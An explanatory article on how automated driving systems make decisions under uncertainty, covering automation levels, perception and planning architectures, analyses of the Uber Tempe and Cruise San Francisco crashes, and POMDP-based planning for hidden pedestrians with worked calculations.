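# Safe decisions by self-driving cars under uncertainty, and the demand that they drive as people expect

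## How a driving system decides, and what can be uncertain

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that drive a car without a human driver. It senses the road with cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses), works out what is there and what will probably happen next, and controls the steering, throttle and brakes accordingly. The technology is in daily commercial use. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reports more than 200 million driverless miles in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). The cars never had a complete picture of the road on those miles, because vans block the view, sensors miss things, and nobody can be certain what a pedestrian intends to do. An ADS has to act despite this uncertainty, around people who have their own expectations of how a car should behave.

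Engineers grade these systems by how much of the driving they take over. The usual scale, set out in SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), runs from Level 0, no automation, to Level 5, full automation, and reserves the term ADS for Levels 3 to 5. A level applies to the feature in use, so one car can have several. At Level 2 a human still supervises. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), for example, can handle a whole trip, but the driver must watch throughout and remains responsible, as Nebot and Berrio Perez explain in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026). At Level 3 the driver may look away but must take over on request. BMW's first Level 3 system, the subject of Werling, Faller and colleagues' *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (2025), works in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. A Level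 4 system never needs a human to take over, but it drives only within set areas and conditions. Robotaxi makers place their vehicles at this level.

Through remote assistance, a Level 4 car can still get advice from a human, who answers its question without steering it. Waymo (2024) says the car stays in control and uses the answer as one input among others. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that a car arguably belongs at Level 3 if it pauses in a live lane to wait for help where a human driver would not pause. Smith was writing about a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. Waymo's cars got through more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that Saturday, but they sent so many confirmation requests at once that some answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the traffic jams.

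### Whether to pass a stopped van

Suppose a delivery van has stopped in a self-driving car's lane, on a street with one lane each way and a double yellow line down the middle, which drivers in the United States may not cross. The car can wait or pull out around the van. *Autonomous Driving is Hard* (Bin Firoz, 2025) calls such choices tactical. They play out over seconds to minutes, and fall between the strategic choice of a route and the operational work of pressing a pedal.

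For two decades most developers split the work into modules. The perception module turns raw sensor data into a list of objects, each with a type, position, size and speed. The sensors complement one another. Lidar captures shape and distance, cameras capture signs and the colour of traffic lights, and radar measures speed and works through rain and fog. Many systems add a detailed map of the street, which Waymo treats as one more input.

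Prediction estimates where everything on the list will go over the next several seconds, including whether the van is about to move. According to VentureBeat's *Here's how Cruise's autonomous cars navigate double-parked cars*, Cruise, then General Motors' driverless-car company, used cues such as the vehicle's distance from the road edge, its brake and hazard lights, its type (delivery trucks double-park a lot), nearby construction, and how scarce parking was. A neural network combined these cues with information from earlier moments, and its confidence increased as the car approached. NuTonomy, another early developer, had its cars assume, when in doubt, that a stopped vehicle had only paused, and wait behind it, according to Popular Science's *Everything self-driving cars calculate before changing lanes*.

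Planning then produces a trajectory, a path with a speed at every point, and a controller turns that into steering and braking.

A system can hold a belief about the van instead of settling on a yes or a no. A belief is a probability distribution over the possible states of the surroundings, given what the sensors have reported. As an invented example, suppose the van is equally likely to be making a delivery or pausing for a moment, and hazard lights flash on 80% of delivering vans and 10% of the others. Once the cameras detect flashing lights, the probability of a delivery rises, by Bayes' rule, to 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1), or about 89%. Waiting for the van to move now looks pointless. The system holds a separate belief about whether the other lane is clear.

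Much of this doubt never reaches the planner. Wang, Lavoie and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy*, trace the loss to the handovers between modules. Detectors usually discard objects that score below a threshold and pass on the rest as boxes, without their scores. If the threshold is 50%, a shape beside the van that is rated 45% likely to be a person reaches the planner as empty road, although a sensible planner would slow down if it had that figure. A shape rated 55% reaches it as a definite person. Tracking adds further errors because it matches each box to one from the moment before, and a wrong match gives a pedestrian another person's past movements.

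A module can pass on its uncertainty in several ways. It can send probabilities along with its bounding boxes. It can send an occupancy grid, which divides the road into cells and estimates whether each one is occupied, but this takes a lot of computation. Or it can pass on the neural network's internal numbers directly. These preserve the most information, but people can hardly interpret them.

### What an end-to-end system learns instead

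Developers train an end-to-end system as a whole to turn sensor data into a trajectory or driving commands, so that every part of it adapts to the final task. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues for this approach because separate modules are optimized for the wrong targets. A perception module can score well on detecting objects and still be poor at finding the ones that matter to the plan.

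Training usually begins with imitation. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, give the standard form. From recordings of human driving, collect N pairs of a situation sᵢ and the action aᵢ that the driver took, then adjust the network's parameters θ to make the average mismatch as small as possible:

L(θ) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(π_θ(sᵢ), aᵢ)

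Here π_θ(sᵢ) is the action the network proposes and ℓ measures its distance from the human's. The network learns to pull out round a van from recordings of many drivers doing so, without anyone writing a rule about hazard lights. But good drivers rarely get into trouble, so the recordings contain few examples of recovering from it. A small error takes the car into a situation the data barely covers, where it makes a larger error. Developers therefore add a second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which Nebot and Berrio Perez describe. The network practises rare and dangerous situations, many of them in simulation, and receives rewards for safe outcomes. A network trained this way to propose trajectories is a learned planner, whether it works alone or as part of a larger system.

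Tesla replaced its hand-written driving code with a single network in 2024. Waymo objects to the pure form of that approach because, it says, nobody can see how such a network reached its decision. "Even the best AI models with trillions of parameters still hallucinate," its head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Waymo has a competing product to sell, and the two companies' systems are closer than its argument suggests, as Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* argues. Guan and colleagues note that many systems called end-to-end keep structured representations inside. Waymo also trains its model end to end.

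According to *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), Waymo's system also produces an explicit output of objects and road features alongside its internal numbers, and a separate onboard check uses this output to test each trajectory. This seems to be the important difference, since every capable system has some world model, an internal representation of its surroundings and how they may change. Another program can compare the plan with that model if the system outputs part of it in a readable form; otherwise, the checker has to build its own representation of the road.

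### Kinds of uncertainty

Statisticians distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance and remains however much anyone knows, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and shrinks as information comes in. The car behind the van faces both, in several forms.

Its sensors make mistakes. Werling and colleagues consider the requirement that a car detect a pedestrian within 50 metres and get the distance right to within one metre. No current perception system meets it every time, and enough testing will always turn up a failure. Redundancy helps a great deal, as their worked example shows. Three sensors of different types each watch 1,000 encounters with pedestrians and miss 0, 1 and 2 of them. The car brakes if at least two of the three detect someone. Since a clean record over 1,000 trials does not prove perfection, the calculation adds one to each sensor's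 misses and two to its trials, for failure probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ of 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. The chance that two or more sensors miss the same pedestrian is then

p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

or about one in 90,000. Testing the whole car as a sealed unit would take some 100,000 successful stops to support the same figure. All of this assumes that the sensors fail independently, as Werling and colleagues acknowledge. If one foul night defeats two of them together, the true figure is worse.

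The van also hides part of the road from the car, which engineers call an occlusion. *Integrating occlusion awareness in urban motion prediction for enhanced autonomous vehicle navigation* (2024) reports a simulation of a very similar decision. A car comes up behind a stopped vehicle, lets an oncoming car pass, and then has to choose whether to pull out or wait. Software that ignores the hidden stretch of road pulls out, and 4.4 seconds after the planned lane change it detects a second oncoming vehicle. By then the car has no safe way out of the wrong lane, and it stops there. Software that allows for an unseen vehicle stays behind the obstacle. A car can also move to get a better view. In the model of driving behind *Resolving uncertainty on the fly* (2023), a driver who moves left within the lane sees past a parked bus sooner, and can speed up sooner if nobody is there. Designers still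 have to choose how much to assume about people who are hidden from view, and *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* (2023) ties that choice directly to the risk that the car poses to pedestrians.

Other people's intentions are also hidden, so the car has to infer them from movement, context and the rules of the road. The van's driver may be about to climb out, and an oncoming driver may be slowing to let the car through or for another reason. A model that predicts a single path with a margin of error tends to average the possibilities. Wang and colleagues give the example of a forecast halfway between turning right and going straight on, which is where the other vehicle is least likely to go. Better models output several paths and a probability for each.

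Some variation would remain even if everyone's goals were known. A cyclist who intends to ride straight past the van may still wobble, and brakes occasionally fail. Collecting more data makes neither event rarer, so the car can only leave room for them.

The hardest cases are those the model does not represent. The University of York's *Staying safe in an uncertain world* recounts that when Volvo began testing in Australia in 2017, its system could recognise deer and elk and predict their paths, but could not cope with kangaroos. A belief spreads probability over the states that the model contains. If the true state is not among them, the probabilities still add up to one, so the system can be confident and wrong. One remedy is to train several models and treat their disagreement as a warning. Waymo uses a large vision-language model, trained on images and text, to supply hints about unusual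 scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a lane that is physically clear. A well-calibrated predictor is right 90% of the time when it assigns 90% confidence to its predictions, but Wang and colleagues find that current predictors often overstate their uncertainty in familiar scenes and understate it in novel ones, where caution matters more for safety.

Chance and ignorance can be hard to tell apart. Werling and colleagues class the sudden appearance of a pedestrian as chance, but add that the distinction is not crucial because both kinds of uncertainty feed into the same estimate of risk. That is reasonable for an engineer estimating the risk of a whole fleet, since some fraction of stopped vans will have a person behind them. For a car approaching one particular van, the uncertainty is ignorance, because someone either is or isn't there, and a view from a metre to the left might show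 which. A car can reduce its ignorance by looking, slowing down or asking, but these all take time.

### Three meanings of human expectations

"Human expectations" can mean what other road users predict the car will do, and a software update can make those predictions out of date across a whole city. Katherine Bindley of the Wall Street Journal recalled in WUKY's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025) that when two cars arrived together at a four-way stop, Waymo's cars used to give way every time, so local drivers could rely on it. Waymo then set out to make the cars "confidently assertive". *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) describes a pedestrian in San Francisco who was startled when one began to accelerate as soon as he was no longer in front of it. He guessed, correctly, that somebody had changed the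 programming.

The phrase can also mean what passengers and the public consider good driving. One regular rider had avoided taking Waymos downtown after spending several minutes stuck in one behind a double-parked car, but was satisfied once the cars began driving more assertively. Another resident told Bindley that they didn't want to be stuck behind a Waymo at a full stop on an empty street, but also didn't quite trust the car to judge when a rolling stop would be safe. These are anecdotes, but they show that designers can count on little agreement about what good driving is.

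The law's requirements can also be uncertain. Legislators wrote traffic rules for human readers, and *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) points out that social norms or a judge's discretion often settle the vague parts and the exceptions. A driving system has to decide how a rule applies before it acts.

These conflict in the case of the stopped van. Waymo's Chris Ludwick told Bindley that a driver may not cross a double yellow line but should not obstruct traffic either, so the law gives reasons both to wait and to go round. A human would go round, and Waymo's cars now do too. The passenger approves and the driver behind expects it, but an oncoming driver may be counting on the car to stay on its side of the line. *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and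 colleagues, 2025) reports how 18 specialists judged a similar case. A passenger will reach an important meeting on time only if the car keeps up its speed, but a cyclist ahead is travelling at half that speed, and passing means crossing double yellow lines into an empty opposite lane. The specialists consistently ranked safety first and were flexible about the rule against crossing. Twelve were academics and six worked in industry, so the result is informed opinion about what a car should do, but weak evidence of what a court or an oncoming driver would accept.

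### Three questions and nine cases

How should the car's uncertainty affect its decisions? Two crashes in which the car misread the scene show the harm such errors can cause. One planning method accounts for the possibility of a hidden pedestrian when choosing a speed, and it needs a rule for weighing a small chance of grave harm against delay. The collision with a child in Santa Monica in January 2026 raises the same problem on a real street.

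One way to check a learned model's decision against the car's own model of its surroundings is to apply the minimum-distance rule from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which is simple enough to work out by hand. A more demanding method tests each planned path against everything that other road users could legally do. Waymo uses an onboard check of this general kind in its commercial service, and the company's failures at school buses, floods and closed roads test how much any such check can catch.

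When the three meanings of human expectations conflict, it is unclear what it would take to meet them. Rulebooks and ratings are attempts to record what kind of driving people prefer, in a form that software can use. British law instead holds the car to the standard of a careful and competent driver, which leaves engineers and courts to work out what such a driver would have done behind the van.

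## Two crashes in which the car misread the scene

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to supervise. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. It lists the software's successive classifications of Herzberg, timed to a tenth of a second.

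The sensors detected her in good time, but the system failed between detection and planning. Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 350 feet (107 metres) away, and the system kept tracking something at her position until the car hit her.

Uber's software labelled each object as a vehicle, a bicycle, a pedestrian or "other". Each label except "other" normally came with a goal, such as following the lane, and the software predicted a path from that goal and the object's earlier positions. But whenever the label changed, the software discarded those positions and treated the object as new. It assumed that anything labelled "other" would stay where it was. It did not give pedestrians away from a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road. It could predict such a crossing only from the speed and direction of someone it had consistently labelled a pedestrian, and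 it never labelled Herzberg as one.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
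| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead |

Working out a velocity takes at least two positions, so after each change of label the software could not tell that the object was moving. When a label lasted a little longer, at 3.9 and 2.5 seconds, the software did predict movement, but in the wrong direction, because it assigned vehicles and bicycles the goal of travelling along their lane. Keeping the old positions might not have been enough, because the software also needed "a person crossing here" among its possible explanations.

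Uber had reason to expect this. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Its operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing away from crosswalks, and the company's training prepared them for it.

The changes of label were a sign that the system had not reliably identified the object, but the planner received only the latest label and the path that went with it. A system that assigned probabilities to several explanations, and updated them as the next section describes, could have used all 5.6 seconds of evidence. A vehicle driving up the left lane at only 10 mph moves forward about 15 feet every second. Herzberg was moving across the lane, so each new position would have made a vehicle less likely and a person crossing more likely.

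### One second of inaction

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the object. By 1.2 seconds, Herzberg was fully in the car's path and there was no longer room to steer around her. The software detected an emergency and then, by design, delayed braking for one second.

Uber called this pause "action suppression". False alarms were common in the developmental system, so the company worried about cars braking violently and unnecessarily. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the software did not alert the operator when the pause began.

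Uber also limited how hard the car could brake after the pause, capping deceleration at 7 m/s² and jerk, the rate at which deceleration builds up, at 5 m/s³. If the car could avoid a collision within those limits, it braked. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually, without braking hard to reduce the force of the impact. The car sounded the alert and began to slow 0.2 seconds before it struck Herzberg at 39 mph.

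The NTSB's figures allow a rough calculation of what these choices cost. At 1.2 seconds the car was travelling at 43 mph, or 19.3 m/s, and had about 22 metres left. Braking at a steady 7 m/s², it needed

19.3² / (2 × 7) ≈ 27 metres

to stop, so it could not have avoided her within Uber's limits. It could have hit her more slowly, but removing the pause alone would have achieved little. With jerk capped at 5 m/s³, the brakes take 1.4 seconds to build up to 7 m/s², which is longer than the car had, and the impact speed would have fallen only to about 35 mph. Uber later raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³. With that change as well, the figure comes down to about 23 mph.

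The Volvo had its own working automatic emergency braking, but Uber switched it off whenever its ADS was in control, even though Uber's replacement was weaker in some respects. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its system active. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. These simulations assumed ideal sensors, so they probably overstate the system's performance, but physical tests by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, also suggested that it would have helped.

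### The operator and the company

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She had looked down towards the phone for about a third of the time the car was moving, and looked down again 6 seconds before the impact. She looked up with about a second left and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

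The NTSB also blamed Uber for relying so heavily on the operator. Decades of research in aviation and industry show that people supervise reliable automation badly and get worse at it as failures become rarer. Uber had nevertheless cut the crew of each car from two to one about five months before the crash, which let it put more cars on the road. It had cameras pointing at its operators but seldom reviewed the footage. Its occasional checks had caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy in under a year. The company had no safety division or formal safety plan, and its head of operations also served as safety manager. The NTSB listed this inadequate safety culture among the contributing causes, along with Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

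This seems fair but incomplete, since "probable cause" places much of the responsibility on one person. Uber's design left the hardest decisions to a human but did not have the software warn that person, and humans are known to do this job poorly.

Uber changed nearly every part of this chain. Its software kept an object's earlier positions when the label changed, and considered that a pedestrian might intend to cross away from a crosswalk. Uber removed action suppression and allowed hard braking even when a collision was unavoidable. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on. Uber also put two people back in each car, installed a system to monitor the driver's attention and set up a separate safety department. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. The simulation tested all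 the software changes together, so it cannot show which of them mattered most.

Uber resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. Two years later it agreed to sell its self-driving division to Aurora, a rival developer.

### The Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco

By October 2023 Cruise was running robotaxis in San Francisco with nobody behind the wheel. At 9.29 p.m. on 2 October, one of them and a human-driven Nissan pulled away side by side from a traffic light. A woman was crossing on the far side of the junction, against the signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph and threw her into the path of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her with its left front wheel and stopped. One-twentieth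 of a second later it set off again and dragged her underneath it for about 20 feet (6 metres), at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise (2024) published two investigations that it had commissioned, neither of them a public inquiry like the NTSB's. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the technical causes in an annex, parts of which Cruise blacked out. Smith (2024) points out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that the law firm's clients included both Cruise and its owner, General Motors. The firm's report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the safety engineer Koopman (2024) combined the timelines in the two documents and drew harsher conclusions.

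One disagreement is about whether the car could have avoided hitting the woman. Almost two seconds before the Nissan struck her, the car's software had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision. But it checked those paths only for conflicts with its own route, and never considered that the Nissan might hit her or what might follow. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided her, and that the car might not have either, even if it had reacted to the first collision. The second conclusion is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation that the car would have missed her entirely if it had requested braking 0.78 seconds before contact, just as she landed in its lane. The Nissan had hit her more than two seconds before that point. The car sent its braking command a quarter of a second before contact.

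Koopman also objects to the car's behaviour earlier in the sequence. While the woman was walking through its lane, it accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph, because a learned model correctly predicted that she would be out of the way by the time it arrived. But California law requires drivers to slow down when approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk, even if the pedestrian will be out of the way in time.

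### Why it pulled over

After a collision, Cruise's software could either stop the car and keep it there or pull it over out of traffic. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the choice depended on what the car had hit, where on the car the impact was, and how severe the collision seemed. The rule was sensible, because a car left in a live lane after a minor scrape is a hazard and holds up traffic. The car pulls over to reach a stable stopped state, which engineers call a "minimal risk condition", although Koopman notes that the name does not guarantee the lowest available risk.

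The software applied this rule after misjudging where the car had hit the woman. It inferred the point of impact from where it had been tracking objects just before the collision. The woman was lying so close to the car that its bodywork hid most of her from the lidar, leaving only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane, in view. The resulting track put her beside the car, so the software recorded a side impact and chose to pull over. The system could no longer classify her, but this did not affect the decision, because it treated any unidentified object in a collision as a possible pedestrian.

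A map error also contributed. The car was already in the outermost lane, where the manoeuvre was supposed to take it, but its map had the wrong label for the edge of that lane. The software therefore did not accept the spot as a place to stop and looked for another. According to Exponent, the car would probably have stayed still if the software had avoided either error.

About two seconds after the car set off, one of its wheels began to spin because the woman's body was resisting the car's movement. The mismatch in wheel speeds grew until the software registered a malfunction and stopped the car, 8.8 seconds after it had first hit her. Otherwise, it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

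### Cruise after the crash

Cruise's senior managers knew about the dragging by the next morning. According to Quinn Emanuel, they decided to show regulators the full video and let it "speak for itself", without mentioning the dragging aloud, but poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing it properly. The firm found no proof that the managers meant to mislead the regulators, but it had not interviewed the regulators. Engineering and safety staff asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer decided the data did not justify it, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case".

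California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise says this was partly because it had failed to disclose the dragging. Two days later Cruise paused its driverless cars everywhere, and in November it recalled the collision software on 950 vehicles. It said the car would have stayed where it was with the updated software. Cruise estimated that the old software could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, there would be between 2 and 20 such collisions over the 200 million driverless miles that Waymo has since reported.

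Vogt resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff (Axios, *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident*, 2024). General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi programme in December 2024.

### What would have changed the outcomes

In Tempe the system discarded its uncertainty before the planner could use it, so the most direct remedy is to keep several possible explanations. Even with the same confused labels, it would also have helped if the software had slowed the car by default whenever it was tracking something on the road ahead that it could not identify consistently. The car was 243 feet (74 metres) from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the crash. If it had begun braking gently then, at 2 m/s², it would have reached that point about a second later, at 23 mph instead of 39. At an ordinary walking pace Herzberg would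 have covered another 1.4 metres in that second, perhaps enough to get clear. The drawback is that such a car would also slow for plastic bags and shadows, and Uber had introduced action suppression to avoid needless braking.

In San Francisco a cautious default alone would have prevented the dragging. The car had already stopped, and a rule that it must not move after hitting a possible pedestrian until a human has looked would have kept it there, whatever the software had recorded about the impact. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) makes this point, and adds that a safety driver in the car could also have prevented the dragging. The wait need not have been long, since remote assistance staff connected to the car within five seconds of the collision, though by then it was already moving. Cruise had a reason to want its cars out of the way, because San Francisco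 officials had been complaining about robotaxis that blocked traffic and emergency crews, but a few minutes' obstruction is acceptable when somebody may be under the car.

Keeping several hypotheses might have led to the same decision. The collision software chose just one of front, rear, left and right. If it had sent the planner even a modest probability that the person was in front of the car or beneath it, there would have been good reason for the car to wait.

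Before it moved again, the car also had evidence against its conclusion that the impact was from the side. It had braked a quarter of a second before the collision because it detected something in the road directly ahead. A check comparing the reason for braking with the recorded point of impact could have flagged the mismatch while the car was stationary. A camera on the left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never identified or tracked them.

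Such a test needs evidence that does not share the original mistake, a requirement that is also hard for Waymo's onboard check to meet. A second program that checked the pullover against the same object tracks would have found the road clear and approved it. The wheel speeds revealed the mistake because they were measured at the axles, independently of the lidar.

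## Planning for a pedestrian who may be hidden

In Tempe the sensors detected a person, but the software misused the data. A parked van, by contrast, can hide someone completely until she steps into the road, and a car that slows only after detecting her may be too close to stop. Its planner therefore has to allow for people its sensors haven't detected.

A phantom road user is a hypothetical person or vehicle that the planner places in a hidden space and gives some probability of being real. *Belief State Planning for Autonomous Driving*, Hubmann's 2019 doctoral thesis written with BMW, applies this method to junctions with large hidden areas. Each phantom has a variable for whether it exists, and the planner simulates how the field of view will change as the car moves.

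### Describing the van as a POMDP

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a mathematical model of choosing a series of actions when the true state is not fully visible. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. Under the definition that Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen (2022), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics*, give, a model of the van needs the following parts:

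- States: the car's position and speed, whether there is a pedestrian behind the van, and if so where she is, how fast she is moving and whether she means to cross.
- Actions: for example, brake, hold speed or accelerate.
- Observations: what the sensors may report, such as "nobody in view" or a person at a certain spot.
- A transition model, P(s′ | s, a): the probability that the state becomes s′ if it is now s and the car takes action a. This covers both how the car brakes and how people walk.
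- An observation model, P(o′ | s′, a): the probability of the report o′ if the new state is s′. For a pedestrian entirely behind the van, "nobody in view" has a probability close to 1.
- A reward, R(s, a): a number for how good it is to take action a in state s, with a large penalty for a collision and a small one for each moment of delay.
- A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

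The car also needs a starting belief, b₀. The solution is a policy, a rule that gives an action for every belief the car might hold.

After each action a and observation o′, Bayes' rule turns the old belief b into a new one:

b′(s′) = P(o′ | s′, a) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) / η

The sum carries the old belief forward in time. The factor in front of it gives more weight to states that make the observation likely. Dividing by η, the total probability of the observation, makes the new probabilities add up to one.

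Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone is standing behind the van, waiting to cross. The car moves forward until its sensors cover half of the places where she could be, and they detect nobody. The chance of detecting nobody is 0.5 if she is there and 1 if she isn't, so the probability that she is there falls to 0.1 × 0.5 / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 1), or about 5%. Once the sensors cover nine-tenths of the space and still detect nobody, it is about 1%. If the car instead stays where it started and its view does not change, detecting nobody is equally likely whether or not she is there, so the probability should stay at 10% however long the car waits.

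Software can get this last point wrong. In *Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction*, Chen, Huang and Chen (2026) simulated a car that represented its belief as a set of imagined pedestrians, called particles, each with a weight. In one version, the belief in a pedestrian decayed to zero while the obstacle still blocked the view. The car sped up, the real pedestrian came into view after about 4.2 seconds, and the car hit her. Chen, Huang and Chen fixed this by putting each unseen particle back at its starting position for as long as that position stayed out of view. The error seems to have come from assuming that every hidden pedestrian soon walks into the open, rather than from Bayes' rule. Under that assumption, an empty road is good evidence that nobody is there, but a real pedestrian may be waiting.

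### Searching for the next action

With t decisions left, the value of a belief is the best total reward the car can expect from it:

V_t(b) = max over a of [ R(b, a) + γ Σ η(o′ | b, a) V_{t−1}(b′) ]

R(b, a) is the immediate reward, averaged over the belief. The sum covers every possible next sensor reading. For each reading, the planner computes the new belief b′ and the most reward the car could expect from there.

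An exact calculation branches at every action and every observation. With three accelerations, ten possible sensor reports and five steps, there are 30⁵ branches, or about 24 million. Planners that run while the car is driving therefore work from samples. Kollarčík and Hanzálek (2024), in *Parameter Adjustments in POMDP-Based Trajectory Planning for Unsignalized Intersections*, describe one such solver, the Adaptive Belief Tree. For the van, it would work like this:

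1. The solver draws particles from the current belief. In most of them there is nobody behind the van, and in a few there is a pedestrian.
2. It takes a particle and tries an action. Once it has tried every action, it picks the one with the highest Q̂(b, a) + c√(log N(b) / N(b, a)). Q̂ is the average total reward that the action has led to so far, N(b) is the number of tries from this belief, and N(b, a) is the number that used this action. The second term favours actions with few tries, and the constant c sets how strongly.
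3. The models supply a random next state, sensor report and reward. Each distinct report starts its own branch, so the car can plan to brake on the branch where someone appears and speed up on the branch where the view is clear.
4. At the planning horizon, a quick look ahead estimates the remaining reward. The solver adds the discounted total to the average for each action along the path.
5. When time runs out, the car carries out the first action with the highest average. It then updates its belief with the real observation, keeps the matching part of the tree and starts again.

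Slowing down can be the best option in this comparison even though the reward has no term for gaining information. Suppose again that the car believes there is a 10% chance of a hidden pedestrian, with invented penalties of 100 for a collision and 5 for stopping to let her cross. If a collision is certain whenever she is there, passing at normal speed has an expected penalty of 10. Creeping forward adds a delay penalty of 2 but reveals whether she is there, so its expected penalty is 2 + 0.1 × 5 = 2.5. A planner that ignored future observations would put creeping at 12, because it would add the delay penalty without reducing the expected penalty of 10 for a collision.

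Hubmann shows the difference in a simulated lane change. The planner that accounted for future observations accelerated towards a narrow gap, planning to merge in front of the rear car if it gave way and behind it if it did not. A planner with the same starting belief that ignored future observations immediately chose to merge behind. So accounting for uncertainty does not always make a car more cautious, because a car that will soon have more information can delay the cautious choice until it is needed.

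A popular shortcut called QMDP assumes that all uncertainty will disappear after the next action. This requires much less computation, but it also removes any reason for the car to act to get a better view, since the method assumes the information will arrive whatever the car does.

### Four ways to choose a speed

A POMDP doesn't specify how much weight to give a small chance of grave harm. A simpler version of the van example, in which the car chooses its speed only once, shows how much that choice depends on the rule for weighing such risks.

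Suppose the car has 10 metres of clear road before the nearest point where someone could step out. It takes 0.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². At speed v it travels 0.5v metres before the brakes act and v²/12 metres while braking, so it can just stop in time if

0.5v + v²/12 = 10

which gives about 8.4 m/s, or 30 km/h. If it goes faster, it hits someone who appears at the worst moment at a speed u, where u² = v² + 6v − 120. At a speed limit of 13.4 m/s (30 mph), the impact speed is 11.8 m/s. Covering the last 30 metres at 8.4 m/s instead of 13.4 takes about 1.4 seconds longer.

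Let p be the probability that someone steps out at just that moment. Let each second of delay cost 1 and a collision cost 1,000,000 × u². On this invented scale, a collision at 10 m/s is as bad as about three years of delay. Four rules then give these speeds, in metres per second:

| Rule | p = 1 in 1 million | p = 1 in 100 million | p = 1 in 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected cost | 8.4 | 10.5 | 13.4 |
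| Collision probability of at most 1 in 10 million | 8.4 | 13.4 | 13.4 |
| Lowest average cost in the worst 1% of cases | 8.4 | 8.4 | 10.5 |
| Able to stop in the worst case | 8.4 | 8.4 | 8.4 |

The expected-cost rule minimises 30/v + p × 1,000,000 × u². This is the standard approach in POMDP research, and Lauri and colleagues define the best policy as the one with the highest expected total reward. The rule assumes that the designer has the right probability and the right weight for an injury, and that enough small savings of time can outweigh an injury. The chosen speed is also very sensitive to p, rising from 8.4 m/s to the limit as p falls from about 1 in 50 million to 1 in 200 million. Nobody can estimate such a small chance for a particular van to within a factor of four.

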